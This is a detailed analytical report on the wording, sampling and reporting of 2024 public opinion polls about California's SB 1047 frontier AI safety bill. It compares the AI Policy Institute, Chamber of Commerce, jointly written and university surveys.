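- Whistleblowers. In the poll, 69 percent wanted broad protection that covered contractors and any safety concern, and 17 percent wanted it limited to direct employees and breaches of the safety plan. That is close to what Anthropic asked for. The company's reasons were that the draft reached as far as food vendors and that a loose definition could lead to leaks of trade secrets, and it added that existing protections in California's labour law would remain.
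- The Frontier Model Division. Voters preferred to keep it by 56 percent to 16, and Anthropic did want to abolish it. This is the most accurate of the comparisons.
- Redaction. By 51 percent to 25, voters thought that companies should not be able to redact their mandatory public safety protocols. Anthropic had proposed that developers publish a protocol, "redacted as appropriate", instead of filing it with the new agency, so the redactions were part of an offer to show the public more. A published plan with no redactions could also help someone trying to steal a model, which is not an obvious point to a person answering a web survey.

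AIPI left out much of the rest of the letter, including changes that voters might have liked or not minded. Anthropic wanted to drop rules on uniform pricing for computing power, which had little to do with catastrophes. It also wanted to extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days, the deadline SB 53 later set.

AIPI also asked more broadly whether the bill should become less strict. In response, 55 percent thought it was good policy as it was, and 23 percent thought it went too far and might chill innovation. Colson concluded that Californians opposed "Anthropic's attempts to water it down". But AIPI's main question barely distinguishes the July bill from Anthropic's version. It describes a duty to run safety tests and liability for developers who neglect precautions and whose models then cause catastrophic harm. It leaves out the power Anthropic most wanted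 to cut back, which is that the July bill would have let the state sue for large penalties even when no harm had occurred. People who supported the bill as described could have supported Anthropic's version for the same reasons.

Ten days after the survey closed, Wiener's August 15 amendments removed the division and narrowed enforcement before harm, although Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) noted that some of the division's powers passed to another state agency. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill could now "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks, but kept some of its concerns. Voters had apparently rejected both changes, yet AIPI's late-August poll, which opened with the same description as July's, found 70 percent support. If the interviews took place after the amendments,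 as the release date suggests, removing provisions that voters had wanted to keep did not visibly reduce support. The simplest explanation is that respondents were judging the description and not the bill's details.

### Objections and replies

Opponents mostly attacked these polls for who was behind them. Garrison Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, wrote in The Guardian that they dismissed the surveys as biased because groups friendly to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted them all. This objection is weak against AIPI's main question, since the wording is public and anyone can judge it. It is stronger against AIPI's choice of follow-up questions and its headlines. Lovely's own article reported that at least 80 percent of Californians supported the bill's liability provisions, a number from the items that AIPI asked without any opposing argument. In the same August survey, support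 for the bill after respondents had heard both sides was 15 points below that figure.

A second objection is to the choice of arguments. Lovely had earlier asked a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill to compare AIPI's wording with the Chamber of Commerce's. The strategist told him that one could argue about "which exact pro and con arguments they should have used" but that AIPI's was "a much fairer question". The strategist was unnamed, belonged to the party whose legislators had written the bill, and was judging AIPI's poll only against a rival's, but the assessment is still about right.

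AIPI's answer to its critics was the September poll, in which Ball's arguments replaced the ones that AIPI had composed on the opponents' behalf.

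## The California Chamber of Commerce poll and the dispute over its wording

The sponsors of SB 1047 had asked voters about the bill's safety duties without mentioning its costs. In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce asked about the costs and left out the safety duties, and 28 percent of respondents supported the bill while 46 percent opposed it. Support was lower than in any other published poll. The Chamber circulated the result just before the Assembly voted, and after the full question became public, the bill's author called the survey a push poll.

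The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online for the survey from August 9 to 12. Rosenblatt (2024) reported the results for the firm in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo addressed to "Interested Parties". The memo gives a margin of error of 3.09 points, which is exactly the figure for a simple random sample of 1,005, and does not explain how the firm recruited or weighted its respondents. It lists the five questions under the heading "Key highlights", so respondents may have answered others. It does not break down the results by party, age or region.

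### The five questions

The survey opened with two neutral questions. Asked how much they had heard recently about AI, 42 percent of respondents answered "a lot" and 45 percent "some". Asked for their view of it, 33 percent were positive, 26 percent negative, 37 percent neutral and 4 percent unsure. Rosenblatt's summary says voters generally feel positive and are excited about what AI can bring to the state, although a third of the sample felt positive and no published question was about excitement.

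Before the third question, respondents read three statements praising the industry: that California had long been a global leader in innovation, that many people believed AI would benefit everyday consumers, and that experts estimated AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs to the state in the next five years. They then rated how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 42 percent chose "very important" and 38 percent "somewhat important".

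Rosenblatt doesn't name the experts. Their jobs figure is hard to believe. California has about 18 million payroll jobs, so adding 11 million in five years would mean growth of around 60 percent. The investment figure is less extreme but still high. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), an article about a study the Chamber promoted nine days after the interviews ended, puts private investment in the Bay Area's AI startups at $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half the world total. Reaching $400 billion in five years would take $80 billion a year, though that sum might include data centres and spending by large companies.

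Just before the question about SB 1047, four out of five respondents agreed that California's lead in AI was important. They then read that the bill could drive the industry away, so supporting it would have seemed to contradict their previous answer. Survey researchers call the influence of earlier questions on later answers an order effect. Readers cannot estimate its size here because the memo describes only one question order and no comparison group.

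The description of SB 1047 in the fourth question is 82 words long, almost the same length as the sponsors' description in May. According to the description, lawmakers had proposed a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and under the new law "small startup companies" could face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It adds that some people thought burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could lead companies to leave the state or the country, taking investment and jobs with them.

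Respondents then gave their opinion of "a proposal like SB 1047", considering "everything you just read":

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 11% |
| Somewhat support | 18% |
| Neutral | 26% |
| Somewhat oppose | 25% |
| Strongly oppose | 21% |

Rosenblatt's total for support is 28 percent rather than 29 because of rounding. Among people who took a side, 38 percent supported the bill. The second question offered both "neutral" and "not sure", but this one offered only "neutral", so respondents who didn't know what to think of SB 1047 had to choose "neutral" or guess.

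The description does not explain the bill's purpose or mention safety tests, biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or any other catastrophic harm. The word "safe" first appears in the fifth question, on whether the federal or state government should set AI policy, and by then respondents had judged the bill.

### Checking the claims against the bill

The relevant version of SB 1047 is the Assembly's July 3 amendment, which was still current when the interviews ended. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) supports part of each claim.

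The July text would indeed have created a new agency, a Board of Frontier Models with a Frontier Model Division under it, inside the state's existing Government Operations Agency. But each developer would have written its own safety protocol and sent the Division a copy; the Division would not have decided how companies built their models. It would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations, charged fees and issued guidance that developers had to "consider". Its most important binding power would have been to reset, by 2027, the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered.

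An opponent of the bill could reply that developers can rarely treat guidance as optional when they may be sued. The Division could have spelled out "more specific components" of developers' duties, and it would have drafted model jury instructions for cases under the act. That is a reasonable argument about where the bill might have led, but the question's wording was still inaccurate. The question also applied the agency's power to "AI models" in general, when the bill covered only the very largest.

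The claim about startups is the least accurate of the three. The $100 million cost threshold excluded any newly trained model that a small startup could afford. Companies that rent out computing clusters also had duties, but only if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to train a covered model in about twelve days. A small startup could not afford such a cluster either. In August 2024, the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *California’s SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* that the requirements were less likely to affect AI startups, at least in the near term.

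The Chamber could have made a better case from the rule on fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on new data. Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer itself, regardless of cost. At prices where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, far beyond most startups. But startups that customised other companies' models had some reason to worry about the future, because computing gets cheaper every year and from 2027 the Division could have chosen a different threshold.

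The phrase "tens of millions of dollars" is accurate for a large developer. From 2026, the bill would have capped penalties at 10 percent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 30 percent for a repeat violation, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. However, a company that could face such a fine would have spent at least ten times as much on a single training run, or more than three times as much in the case of a repeat violation, which is hard to reconcile with the word "small".

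The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" does not match the bill's enforcement rules. The bill would have penalized companies for breaking the duties it set out, such as writing a protocol and following it. The attorney general or, in whistleblower cases, the labor commissioner would have had to sue, and a judge or jury would have decided. A court could have ordered a company to shut down a model, but only if the model had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

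The last claim, that companies might leave, was a prediction opponents did make, and the question attributes it to "some". AIPI had included the same prediction in its summary of the opponents' case, but its respondents also read the supporters' side, while Bold Decision's respondents read no reply. One obvious reply was that moving its office to Texas would not have helped a company that still did business in California. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that several researchers at leading AI companies had scoffed at the idea of an exodus. They were anonymous, and researchers do not usually decide where a company locates, but the Chamber offered no evidence that companies would leave. Its economic study estimated what the state would lose if AI companies left or closed, not how likely they were to do so.

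By the time the Chamber circulated the poll, the bill had changed. Wiener's August 15 amendments, which dropped the Frontier Model Division, came three days after the interviews ended, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported them the next day. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, lists the other changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that threshold, which exempted the startups that the Chamber could most plausibly have worried about.

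The Chamber's claim about a new agency remained partly true. The Board of Frontier Models survived and grew from five members to nine, and *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, notes that the board would still issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits. But an assemblymember who saw the poll in late August would have seen reactions to a regulator that the bill no longer created. Rosenblatt gives the dates of the interviews but does not mention the amendments.

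### "Great concern"

In his summary, Rosenblatt writes that likely voters "express great concern" that legislation such as SB 1047 may hamper innovation and hurt jobs and the California economy. None of the published questions asked whether respondents were concerned about anything, or what effect the bill would have on innovation, jobs or the economy. Respondents had read in the fourth question that companies might take jobs and investment out of the state, and Rosenblatt then reported this claim as their own worry.

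The respondents' opposition is some evidence that the claim persuaded them, but it doesn't show which part did. Some may have disliked the new agency, some may have thought it unfair to fine small companies, and some may have opposed the bill because the description gave no reason for it. To find out whether voters worried about jobs, the firm would have had to ask them, ideally before telling them that jobs were at risk.

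Rosenblatt does the same with the fifth question. He writes that voters have "serious concerns about state driven regulation such SB 1047", but the question did not mention the bill and asked only which level of government could best address AI policy. He is more careful in the paragraph on the main result, where he first explains that respondents answered after being "presented information" about the proposed law. The heading above it, "46% oppose SB1047 compared to just 28% support", omits this qualification.

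### The release

On the morning of August 28, the day of the Assembly vote, *Newsom’s scaled-back surrogate role* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), an edition of Politico's California Playbook newsletter, reported that supporters and opponents of SB 1047 were "brandishing divergent polls" to influence assemblymembers. The Chamber was circulating a poll in which a plurality opposed the bill. People who work in and around the Capitol read the newsletter daily, so this was an efficient way to reach legislators before they voted.

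In their short item, Gardiner and Korte explained that voters had opposed the bill "after hearing" that it could push investment and jobs out of California. They also quoted a phrase from the fourth question, so they had evidently seen at least part of it. In the next paragraph, they gave AIPI's new figure of 70 percent and briefly explained how AIPI had described the bill. They left out the claim about fines on small startups, which was the part most at odds with the bill's text. They also didn't mention that the interviews predated the amendments, and they gave no numbers from the Chamber's poll.

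The American Prospect reported that the Chamber did not publish the full results at first, then added them to its website without announcement that afternoon or evening. Lovely had obtained the questionnaire by then and printed the main question in full in an article published after the Assembly's first count. Legislators may have received the memo directly from the Chamber, but the public debate about the wording began only when the vote was almost over. The Assembly passed the bill anyway. The American Prospect later corrected its story, which had wrongly suggested that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz had seen the data early.

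Rosenblatt and the newsletter's writers did not comment before the article appeared. Denise Davis, answering for the Chamber, said that the question came directly from language in the bill, and she highlighted the text on financial penalties. Her answer is fair for the amounts, which follow from the 10 and 30 percent rules, but it does not cover the rest of the poll's sentence. The July text mentions startups in its opening findings, which declare that the state should make sure they have access to AI innovation and computing power. The penalties appear elsewhere and apply to companies far larger than the question implied.

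Wiener replied that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring," which goes too far. In mid-August his bill still included a new regulatory body, and its penalties could have reached the sums in the question. His complaint is fair about the claims on startups and bureaucrats, and by the time he replied it was also fair about the regulatory body.

Teri Olle, whose group was one of the bill's sponsors, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst" and argued that even with leading questions the Chamber "couldn't muster a majority opposition". Of the respondents who took a position, however, 62 percent opposed the bill. Her criticism of the wording was sound, but two weeks later her organisation's national affiliate commissioned the YouGov poll that described SB 1047 without mentioning any drawbacks.

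The unnamed Democratic strategist who had preferred AIPI's wording thought the Chamber's question "really badly biased" and was surprised that opposition had reached only 46 percent "after such a push question". Supporters later exaggerated the wording. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the campaign relied on anonymous sources from the supporters' side, summarises the question in capital letters as asking about a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. The Chamber's wording contains neither "horrible" nor "innovation", though the post does link to it.

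### Was it a push poll?

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, uses the term only in its strict sense, for political telemarketing disguised as research. AAPOR (2022) lists the signs by which respondents and journalists can usually recognise such calls, and most of them can be compared with the Chamber's survey:

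| Sign of a push poll | The Chamber's survey |
|---|---|
| Only one or a few questions, all on one issue | Five published questions on AI, one of them describing the bill |
| Uniformly negative or positive descriptions | Wholly negative on the bill, positive on the industry |
| Many thousands of people contacted | 1,005 interviews |
| No random sample | Online interviews, with no account of how the firm recruited people |
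| Hard to find out who did the interviews | The memo names the firm and gives a partner's email address |

The Chamber's poll was a genuine survey, because a thousand interviews are too few to sway a state with more than 22 million registered voters. The sample falls within AAPOR's usual range for genuine surveys, 400 to 1,500 interviews. The Chamber also wanted the answers to show to legislators. Whether the sample was random is a poor test here, because AIPI's surveys also relied on web panels and AAPOR wrote its criteria mainly for telephone calls.

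Politicians often use the term "push poll" more loosely than pollsters do. Inside Elections' *Don't Call it a Push Poll* describes an earlier dispute involving Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, in which the Democratic pollster Mark Mellman objected that a poll testing negative lines of attack was not a push poll. The article traces the strict definition to the mid-1990s, when the American Association of Political Consultants and then AAPOR condemned the practice, and notes that pollsters from both parties have accepted that definition since. They distinguish a push poll from a "push question", a loaded question within a real survey. Wiener combined the two terms when he called the Chamber's wording a "push poll question", while the strategist correctly called it a "push question".

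Some in the polling trade are very tolerant of push questions, so that label does not settle whether this one was acceptable. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) treats loaded questions as legitimate in a survey of 500 to 1,000 people, and quotes the view that it doesn't matter how negative a message is if the purpose is to learn whether it would be useful in an election. *Push polls*, from the Insights Association, the market research industry's trade body, accepts that a serious poll may even contain incorrect information.

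AAPOR is stricter. It allows message tests to sound like campaign ads, but judges them by the same ethical standards as any other poll and asks first whether they include "any false or misleading statements". The claim that SB 1047 would make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying officials is at least misleading, so it would have failed this test in July, and more clearly in late August. AAPOR also generally expects message tests to mention both sides of an issue, which the Chamber's published questions did not do.

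The sponsors' one-sided polls also fail to meet that last expectation, but every sentence in their description matched a duty or power in the bill. The Chamber's description included one sentence that did not, and that sentence was the most likely to have angered people.

### What the result can legitimately show

As a message test, the Chamber's poll roughly measures how voters would react if they heard only the opponents' case. Opponents could then expect to lead by 18 points, with a quarter of voters undecided. That result is useful to a lobby deciding whether to pay for a public campaign, and it might interest a legislator who expects to face such advertisements at the next election.

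The survey is weak even for this purpose. The usual method is to ask for an opinion, present the argument, and ask again, as David Binder Research did in May. Bold Decision published no earlier question about SB 1047, so readers can't measure any change in opinion. It also put the agency, the fines and the departing companies into one question. A firm testing which argument worked would have shown each one to a separate, randomly chosen group.

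In a real campaign, supporters would point out the $100 million threshold as soon as an advertisement mentioned small startups, so an argument that depends on voters not knowing about the threshold would do better in a survey than on television.

The Chamber could have presented its number honestly by reporting that 46 percent opposed the bill after reading the opponents' arguments. Politico's reporters added roughly that qualification. The Chamber eventually published the text that respondents had read, which David Binder Research did not do for its 82 percent result.

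## The poll written jointly by a supporter and a critic of SB 1047

AIPI's summer polls on SB 1047 gave respondents arguments for and against the bill, but AIPI wrote both sides. In September 2024, its founder, Daniel Colson, wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at the Mercatus Center. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters online on September 13 and 14, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, and found 62 percent in support and 25 percent opposed, close to AIPI's earlier results. But the supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15 on the questions that followed.

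### How the two came to work together

AIPI presented the project as a reply to criticism of earlier surveys, without naming the critics. Astral Codex Ten, whose sources were on the bill's side, reported instead that supporters arranged the joint poll in answer to the Chamber of Commerce's. The dates fit both accounts, since the Chamber's wording had become public about two weeks before the interviews. The design fits AIPI's account better, because supporters could discredit the Chamber's question by printing it, but to answer the complaint that friends of the bill had produced the favourable polls, AIPI needed a critic to put his name to the questions.

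Ball was a relatively friendly critic. The day after the veto, he published *What Comes After SB 1047?* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, calling the bill "sweeping" and Newsom "wise" to have blocked it. But he also described the AI safety movement as "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress, and he suggested splitting the bill so that audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules could be considered separately.

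AIPI's release quotes neither author, and Ball's post on the veto does not mention the poll. The changes to the questions between July and September are therefore the best guide to what he disliked in the earlier ones. The supporters' argument hardly changed, but the opponents' argument was almost entirely new.

### What respondents read

The main question began with a 64-word description of the bill. As described, the bill would require developers of large AI models to follow safety protocols, undergo audits and certify compliance. It would also create a state board to regulate the models and let the attorney general sue over violations. This summarizes the final text better than AIPI's July wording, which left out the state body. The description also gave the bill's full title, so respondents saw the words "Safe and Secure Innovation" before anything else about it. The title might have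 given supporters a small advantage, and the mention of the board, audits and certificates might have given opponents one.

The description did not mention the $100 million threshold. It also referred to developers "in California", although the bill covered developers elsewhere too. Ball thought the bill's reach was one of its main problems. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, he said that a company came under the bill if it distributed a product or employed a single person in the state.

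A 37-word argument against the bill followed the description. AIPI's July version had focused on fear mongering, red tape and departing companies. In September, respondents read that the bill could centralise power within the industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which opponents believe is essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Both versions mentioned open source, but the September version gave ordinary voters more reason to care because it described harm to everyone who benefits from competition, rather than to a group of developers whom most voters will never meet.

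Ball explained the reasoning behind it to Rozenshtein and colleagues. A developer of an open-source model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define its capabilities, and anyone can then download and retrain it. A company like Meta cannot see what people do with its model, whereas OpenAI can see what users ask ChatGPT. If the law holds the original developer responsible for harm that its model helps to cause, the developer's safest choice is not to publish the weights. Startups and academics who build on free models would then depend on a few companies that sell access. Ball conceded that the drafters had exempted open-source models from the shutdown rule, but he could not see how open models that were much more capable would be compatible with the bill.

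The question gave respondents the conclusion without these steps and did not define "open-source AI". The supporters' 39 words warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, which need no explanation. The two arguments were nearly equal in length, and each was one that its side really made, but the supporters' argument was easier to understand.

The order of the arguments also changed, from opponents last in July to supporters last in September. Pollsters usually show each order to a random half of the sample, which cancels any advantage of position and lets them measure it. AIPI printed only one version and did not mention rotating the arguments. If respondents give more weight to the last argument, the change helped the bill.

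Together, these changes made little difference to the main result. Among respondents with a view, support was 75 percent in July, 72 percent in early August and 71 percent in the joint poll. Among all respondents, support in the joint poll was further below AIPI's late-August figure of 70 percent than chance would normally explain, but only three points below the early-August figure. Opinion may also have moved in the meantime, as prominent Democrats came out against the bill.

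### The results, and why the lead shrank

The same people answered every question, so random sampling error cannot explain the differences between the table's rows. The last column gives the share of respondents with a view who took the first position in the row.

| What respondents judged | First position | Second position | Neither | Share of those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose SB 1047 | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
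| Agree more with supporters' or opponents' arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% | 66% |
| Side with supporters or critics, after reading who they were | 48% | 33% | 19% | 59% |
| Worry more about misuse or about concentrated power | 54% | 31% | 15% | 64% |

Earlier AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polls suggest that the supporters' lead did not shrink mainly because the second and third questions asked about the arguments rather than the bill. People can support a bill and still find the arguments evenly matched, but AIPI's toplines show supporters leading by 39 points on the bill and 41 on the arguments in July, and by 40 and 54 in early August. When AIPI wrote both sides, asking about the arguments had if anything increased the supporters' lead.

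The joint poll's second question added the opponents' arguments that legislation should focus on the harms AI is causing now and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. Twenty-eight percent of respondents agreed with the opponents, compared with 16 percent in both of AIPI's earlier polls. This is the clearest sign that a critic's help affected the results. AIPI had been giving respondents a weaker case against the bill than critics could make, which partly explains the 16 percent.

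The argument for federal regulation may account for much of the opposition to the bill. Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI also wanted Washington to regulate AI. In a separate question of the joint poll, 34 percent thought only the federal government should do so, a larger share than opposed the bill in any of the poll's questions.

AIPI and Ball added lists of the bill's supporters and critics to the third question. The supporters included most of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and a large service workers' union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, along with startups, investors, and unnamed academic and civil society groups. Respondents also read further objections that the bill was vague and burdensome and would hit small companies hardest.

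Democrats account for most of the change at this point. They sided with supporters by 61 to 24 on the arguments alone but by 50 to 32 after seeing the names, which cut the lead from 37 points to 18. Among Republicans the lead went from 11 points to 9. The most likely reason is that Democrats recognised Pelosi and Breed as their own politicians, while Musk had endorsed Donald Trump two months earlier. New arguments about red tape would normally have moved Republicans at least as much as Democrats. However, AIPI did not test the names and the objections separately, so the poll does not show how much each contributed.

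The list of names was also incomplete, with some omissions favoring the supporters and others the critics. Fortune (2024) had reported in July that the eminent AI scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed the bill. AIPI's summary of the question names the supporters' scientists but not the critics'. It also leaves out OpenAI, Meta and Google, which Astral Codex Ten lists as opponents. Many voters distrust large technology companies, so naming them would probably have hurt the critics. It would also have given respondents a reason to doubt that the bill would concentrate power in those companies, though a large company can oppose a rule even if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more.

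The question on misuse and concentrated power set Ball's main argument against the supporters' main argument. More people worried about bad actors using AI than about power becoming concentrated in Big Tech and closed models. However, 31 percent chose concentration and 25 percent had opposed the bill, so at least 6 percent of respondents worried more about concentrated power and still did not oppose SB 1047. The answers do not show how convincing respondents found Ball's argument about the bill, because the question was only about which danger worried them more. A respondent could fear biological weapons most and still think SB 1047 was a poor defence against them.

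As respondents read more of the case against the bill, support fell by 14 percentage points and opposition rose by 8, which suggests that many of the first answers were not firmly held. Supporters can fairly reply that support still led by 15 points after critics had made a fuller case and named powerful allies.

### The arguments that dropped out

Ball represented one kind of opponent. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the opposition included libertarians, academics, open-source developers, startups and investors, and several members of Congress. Business lobbies had relied on other arguments, some of which are missing from the joint poll. AIPI's release does not mention companies leaving California, although OpenAI had predicted this three weeks earlier and the Chamber had built its question around it. Nor does it mention jobs or the claim, reported by Fortune in July, that the bill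 would help China take the lead in AI.

Compliance costs appear only in the third question, in general phrases about burdensome rules mixed with the names. Respondents were given no estimate of what an audit might cost or what a developer would spend on protocols and certificates, so they could not weigh those costs. Including estimates might have raised or lowered support, since the bill applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning one.

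AIPI had asked once before about the fear that companies would leave, in the last question of its July survey. Respondents chose between California leading on regulation because it is a centre of innovation and avoiding "overly harsh" rules that could push companies out. They preferred leading, by 57 percent to 16. That result is mildly reassuring for supporters, but AIPI wrote both options, and opponents' arguments also drew 16 percent before Ball helped to write them. A jointly written version of this question would have been more useful than another result on cyberattacks.

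The release also does not report opinion on separate parts of the bill, although AIPI's July toplines do. This is unfortunate, because Ball thought some parts were good but the package as a whole was bad. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that publishing safety plans was a good idea in general, and he thought audits might be worth pursuing. His strongest legal objection was that nobody knew what "reasonable care" or "materially enabled" would mean for a frontier model, but the poll presented this to respondents only as a complaint about vague language. That sort of objection is hard to convey adequately in a web survey.

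### What joint authorship fixes

The main benefit of a joint questionnaire is that each side can stop the other from caricaturing its position. Readers who distrusted AIPI also had some assurance that a critic had read the questions before respondents did. That assurance extends only to faults in the wording that both writers recognize. Neither seems to have objected to leaving "open-source" undefined, possibly because both knew the subject too well to notice the omission.

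A jointly worded poll can still have an unrepresentative sample. If people who join web panels view technology differently from other voters, and the weighting does not correct for this, even a fair question will produce inaccurate results.

The joint wording also could not supply knowledge that respondents lacked. Ball recalled that much of the debate over SB 1047 took place on Twitter and Substack and that conventional media joined in late, so most voters were probably forming an opinion from the 140 words in front of them. Ball's post on the veto suggests that some support also came from a general dislike of AI. He wrote that members of the actors' union had backed the bill for that reason, and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, found similar hostility in its own survey. It had tried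 to word the questions neutrally, but several respondents complained that the wording favoured the industry.

Some methods give people time to learn. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado deliberate on proposals in Colorado's AI law, and compared their answers with those of control groups. This shows what people think after hearing a subject discussed, which is more useful for judging a complicated bill than for predicting an election. But it is slow and expensive, and Colson and Ball had about two weeks before Newsom's deadline.

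The last weakness was in how the results were announced. Colson and Ball wrote the questions together, but AIPI released the results on its own website, under a title that called Ball an "Anti-Bill Economist", although the biography at the end does not describe him as an economist. The ratio in the title comes from the first question, the most favourable to the bill. Astral Codex Ten called the poll an "adversarial collaboration" and repeated only the 62 to 25 result. In research, that term usually covers the interpretation of the results as well as the design. Colson and Ball could have agreed before the interviews which figure would lead the announcement, or published a statement from each of them beside it.

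## How much of the gap comes from wording, answer options and sampling

The joint poll's 62 percent is near the middle of the results published on SB 1047 in 2024, which include 28 percent, 59 percent, two figures in the high seventies and 82 percent. Pollsters asked voters about the bill in at least eight surveys between May and September. One from outside the campaign, the University of Southern California's *State poll* (2024), found that 56.9 percent of 1,685 likely California voters supported the bill and 14.7 percent opposed it. Political scientists there and at two state universities interviewed the voters between September 12 and 25, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

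The percentages and margins of error below come from the pollsters. The comparisons between polls are this report's own calculations from those figures.

### Chance, and who answered

Two polls that ask the same electorate the same question can still differ because of sampling. The margin of error for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For AIPI's early August poll (4.9 points) and the Chamber of Commerce's (3.09), that comes to 5.8 points. The gap between 65 and 28 percent is more than six times as wide, so chance explains very little of it.

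Support rose 6 points between AIPI's July and early August polls, from 59 to 65 percent. The combined margin of error for those two polls is 7.1 points, so the rise may be due to sampling error alone. By late August, AIPI reported 70 percent support, 11 points above July. The combined margin for the July and late August polls is 6.7 points, so something besides sampling had probably changed.

All this depends on the margins of error, which the pollsters calculated differently. For a result near 50 percent, the simple formula is 98 divided by the square root of the number of interviews, which gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people. The AI Policy Institute reported a margin of 5.2 points for its 1,000 July respondents, which the simple formula would give for about 355 interviews.

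The loss comes from weighting. Suppose a pollster has 1,000 respondents and counts 800 of them as half a person each and the other 200 as three people each. The weighted total is still 1,000, but 200 people now supply 60 percent of the result, so a few unusual respondents among them can shift it. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 1,000,000 divided by 2,000, or 500. AIPI's July weights must have been even more uneven. Part of the reason may be that AIPI weighted on "survey engagement". In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a later national survey, AIPI explains that it gives less weight to respondents who fail attention checks.

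| Poll | Interviews | Stated margin (points) | Random sample with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 2024 | 800 | 3.5 | about 800 |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 | 5.2 | 355 |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 1,000 | 4.9 | 400 |
| Chamber of Commerce (Rosenblatt), August | 1,005 | 3.09 | 1,005 |
| YouGov (Economic Security Project Action), September | 1,136 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
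| Joint poll (AIPI and Ball), September | 1,018 | 3.5 | 780 |
| USC, September | 1,685 | 2.4 | about 1,685 |

AIPI looks like the least precise pollster in the table, but it was also one of the more candid about its margin of error. The margins for the Binder, Chamber and USC polls match the formula for an unweighted random sample, so either those pollsters barely weighted their data or, more likely, they left weighting out of the calculation. The Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan research body that polls the state regularly, included it that September. Its *Californians and Their Government* (2024) gives a margin of 3.7 points for 1,071 likely voters, the same as for an unweighted random sample of about 700. If weighting reduced the precision of the Chamber's survey as much as it did AIPI's in July, the Chamber's true margin was around 5.2 points, and chance could then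 separate the two August polls by 7 points instead of 6.

YouGov also warns in its methodology note that its margin of error leaves out "potential selection bias in panel participation". For an online panel, the margin is best read as a rough guide to how much the result would vary if the same firm repeated the same procedure.

Differences between the Chamber's and AIPI's panels probably account for only a few points of the August gap. Republicans were the least favourable group in AIPI's early August poll, and 57 percent of them supported the bill. If the Chamber had interviewed only Republicans, and they had answered AIPI's question as AIPI's Republicans did, support would still have been 57 percent, compared with the 28 percent the Chamber found. Even July's figure for Republicans, 44 percent, is 16 points above the Chamber's result. Samples can differ in other ways, though few traits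 divided opinion on the bill as sharply as party did. AIPI also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, with the same wording and target population, and reports that the results "tracked closely", but it gives no figures and is vouching for its own method.

### Neutral, "not sure" and the forced choice

Pollsters on SB 1047 differed in how they let respondents avoid taking a side. The Chamber offered "neutral", AIPI offered "not sure", and YouGov offered "not sure" on the bill but only "sign" or "reject" on the governor's decision. Counting only respondents who took a side removes most of the effect of these differences.

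| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September (national) | 78% | 12% | 10% | 87% |
| USC, September | 57% | 15% | 28% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| Joint poll, September | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |

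The Binder poll is missing because the firm published no figure for opposition.

On this measure the gap between the two August polls shrinks from 37 points to 34, so the answer options explain about three points of it. Even if every respondent who chose "neutral" in the Chamber's poll had supported the bill, support would have reached 54 percent, 11 points below AIPI's figure.

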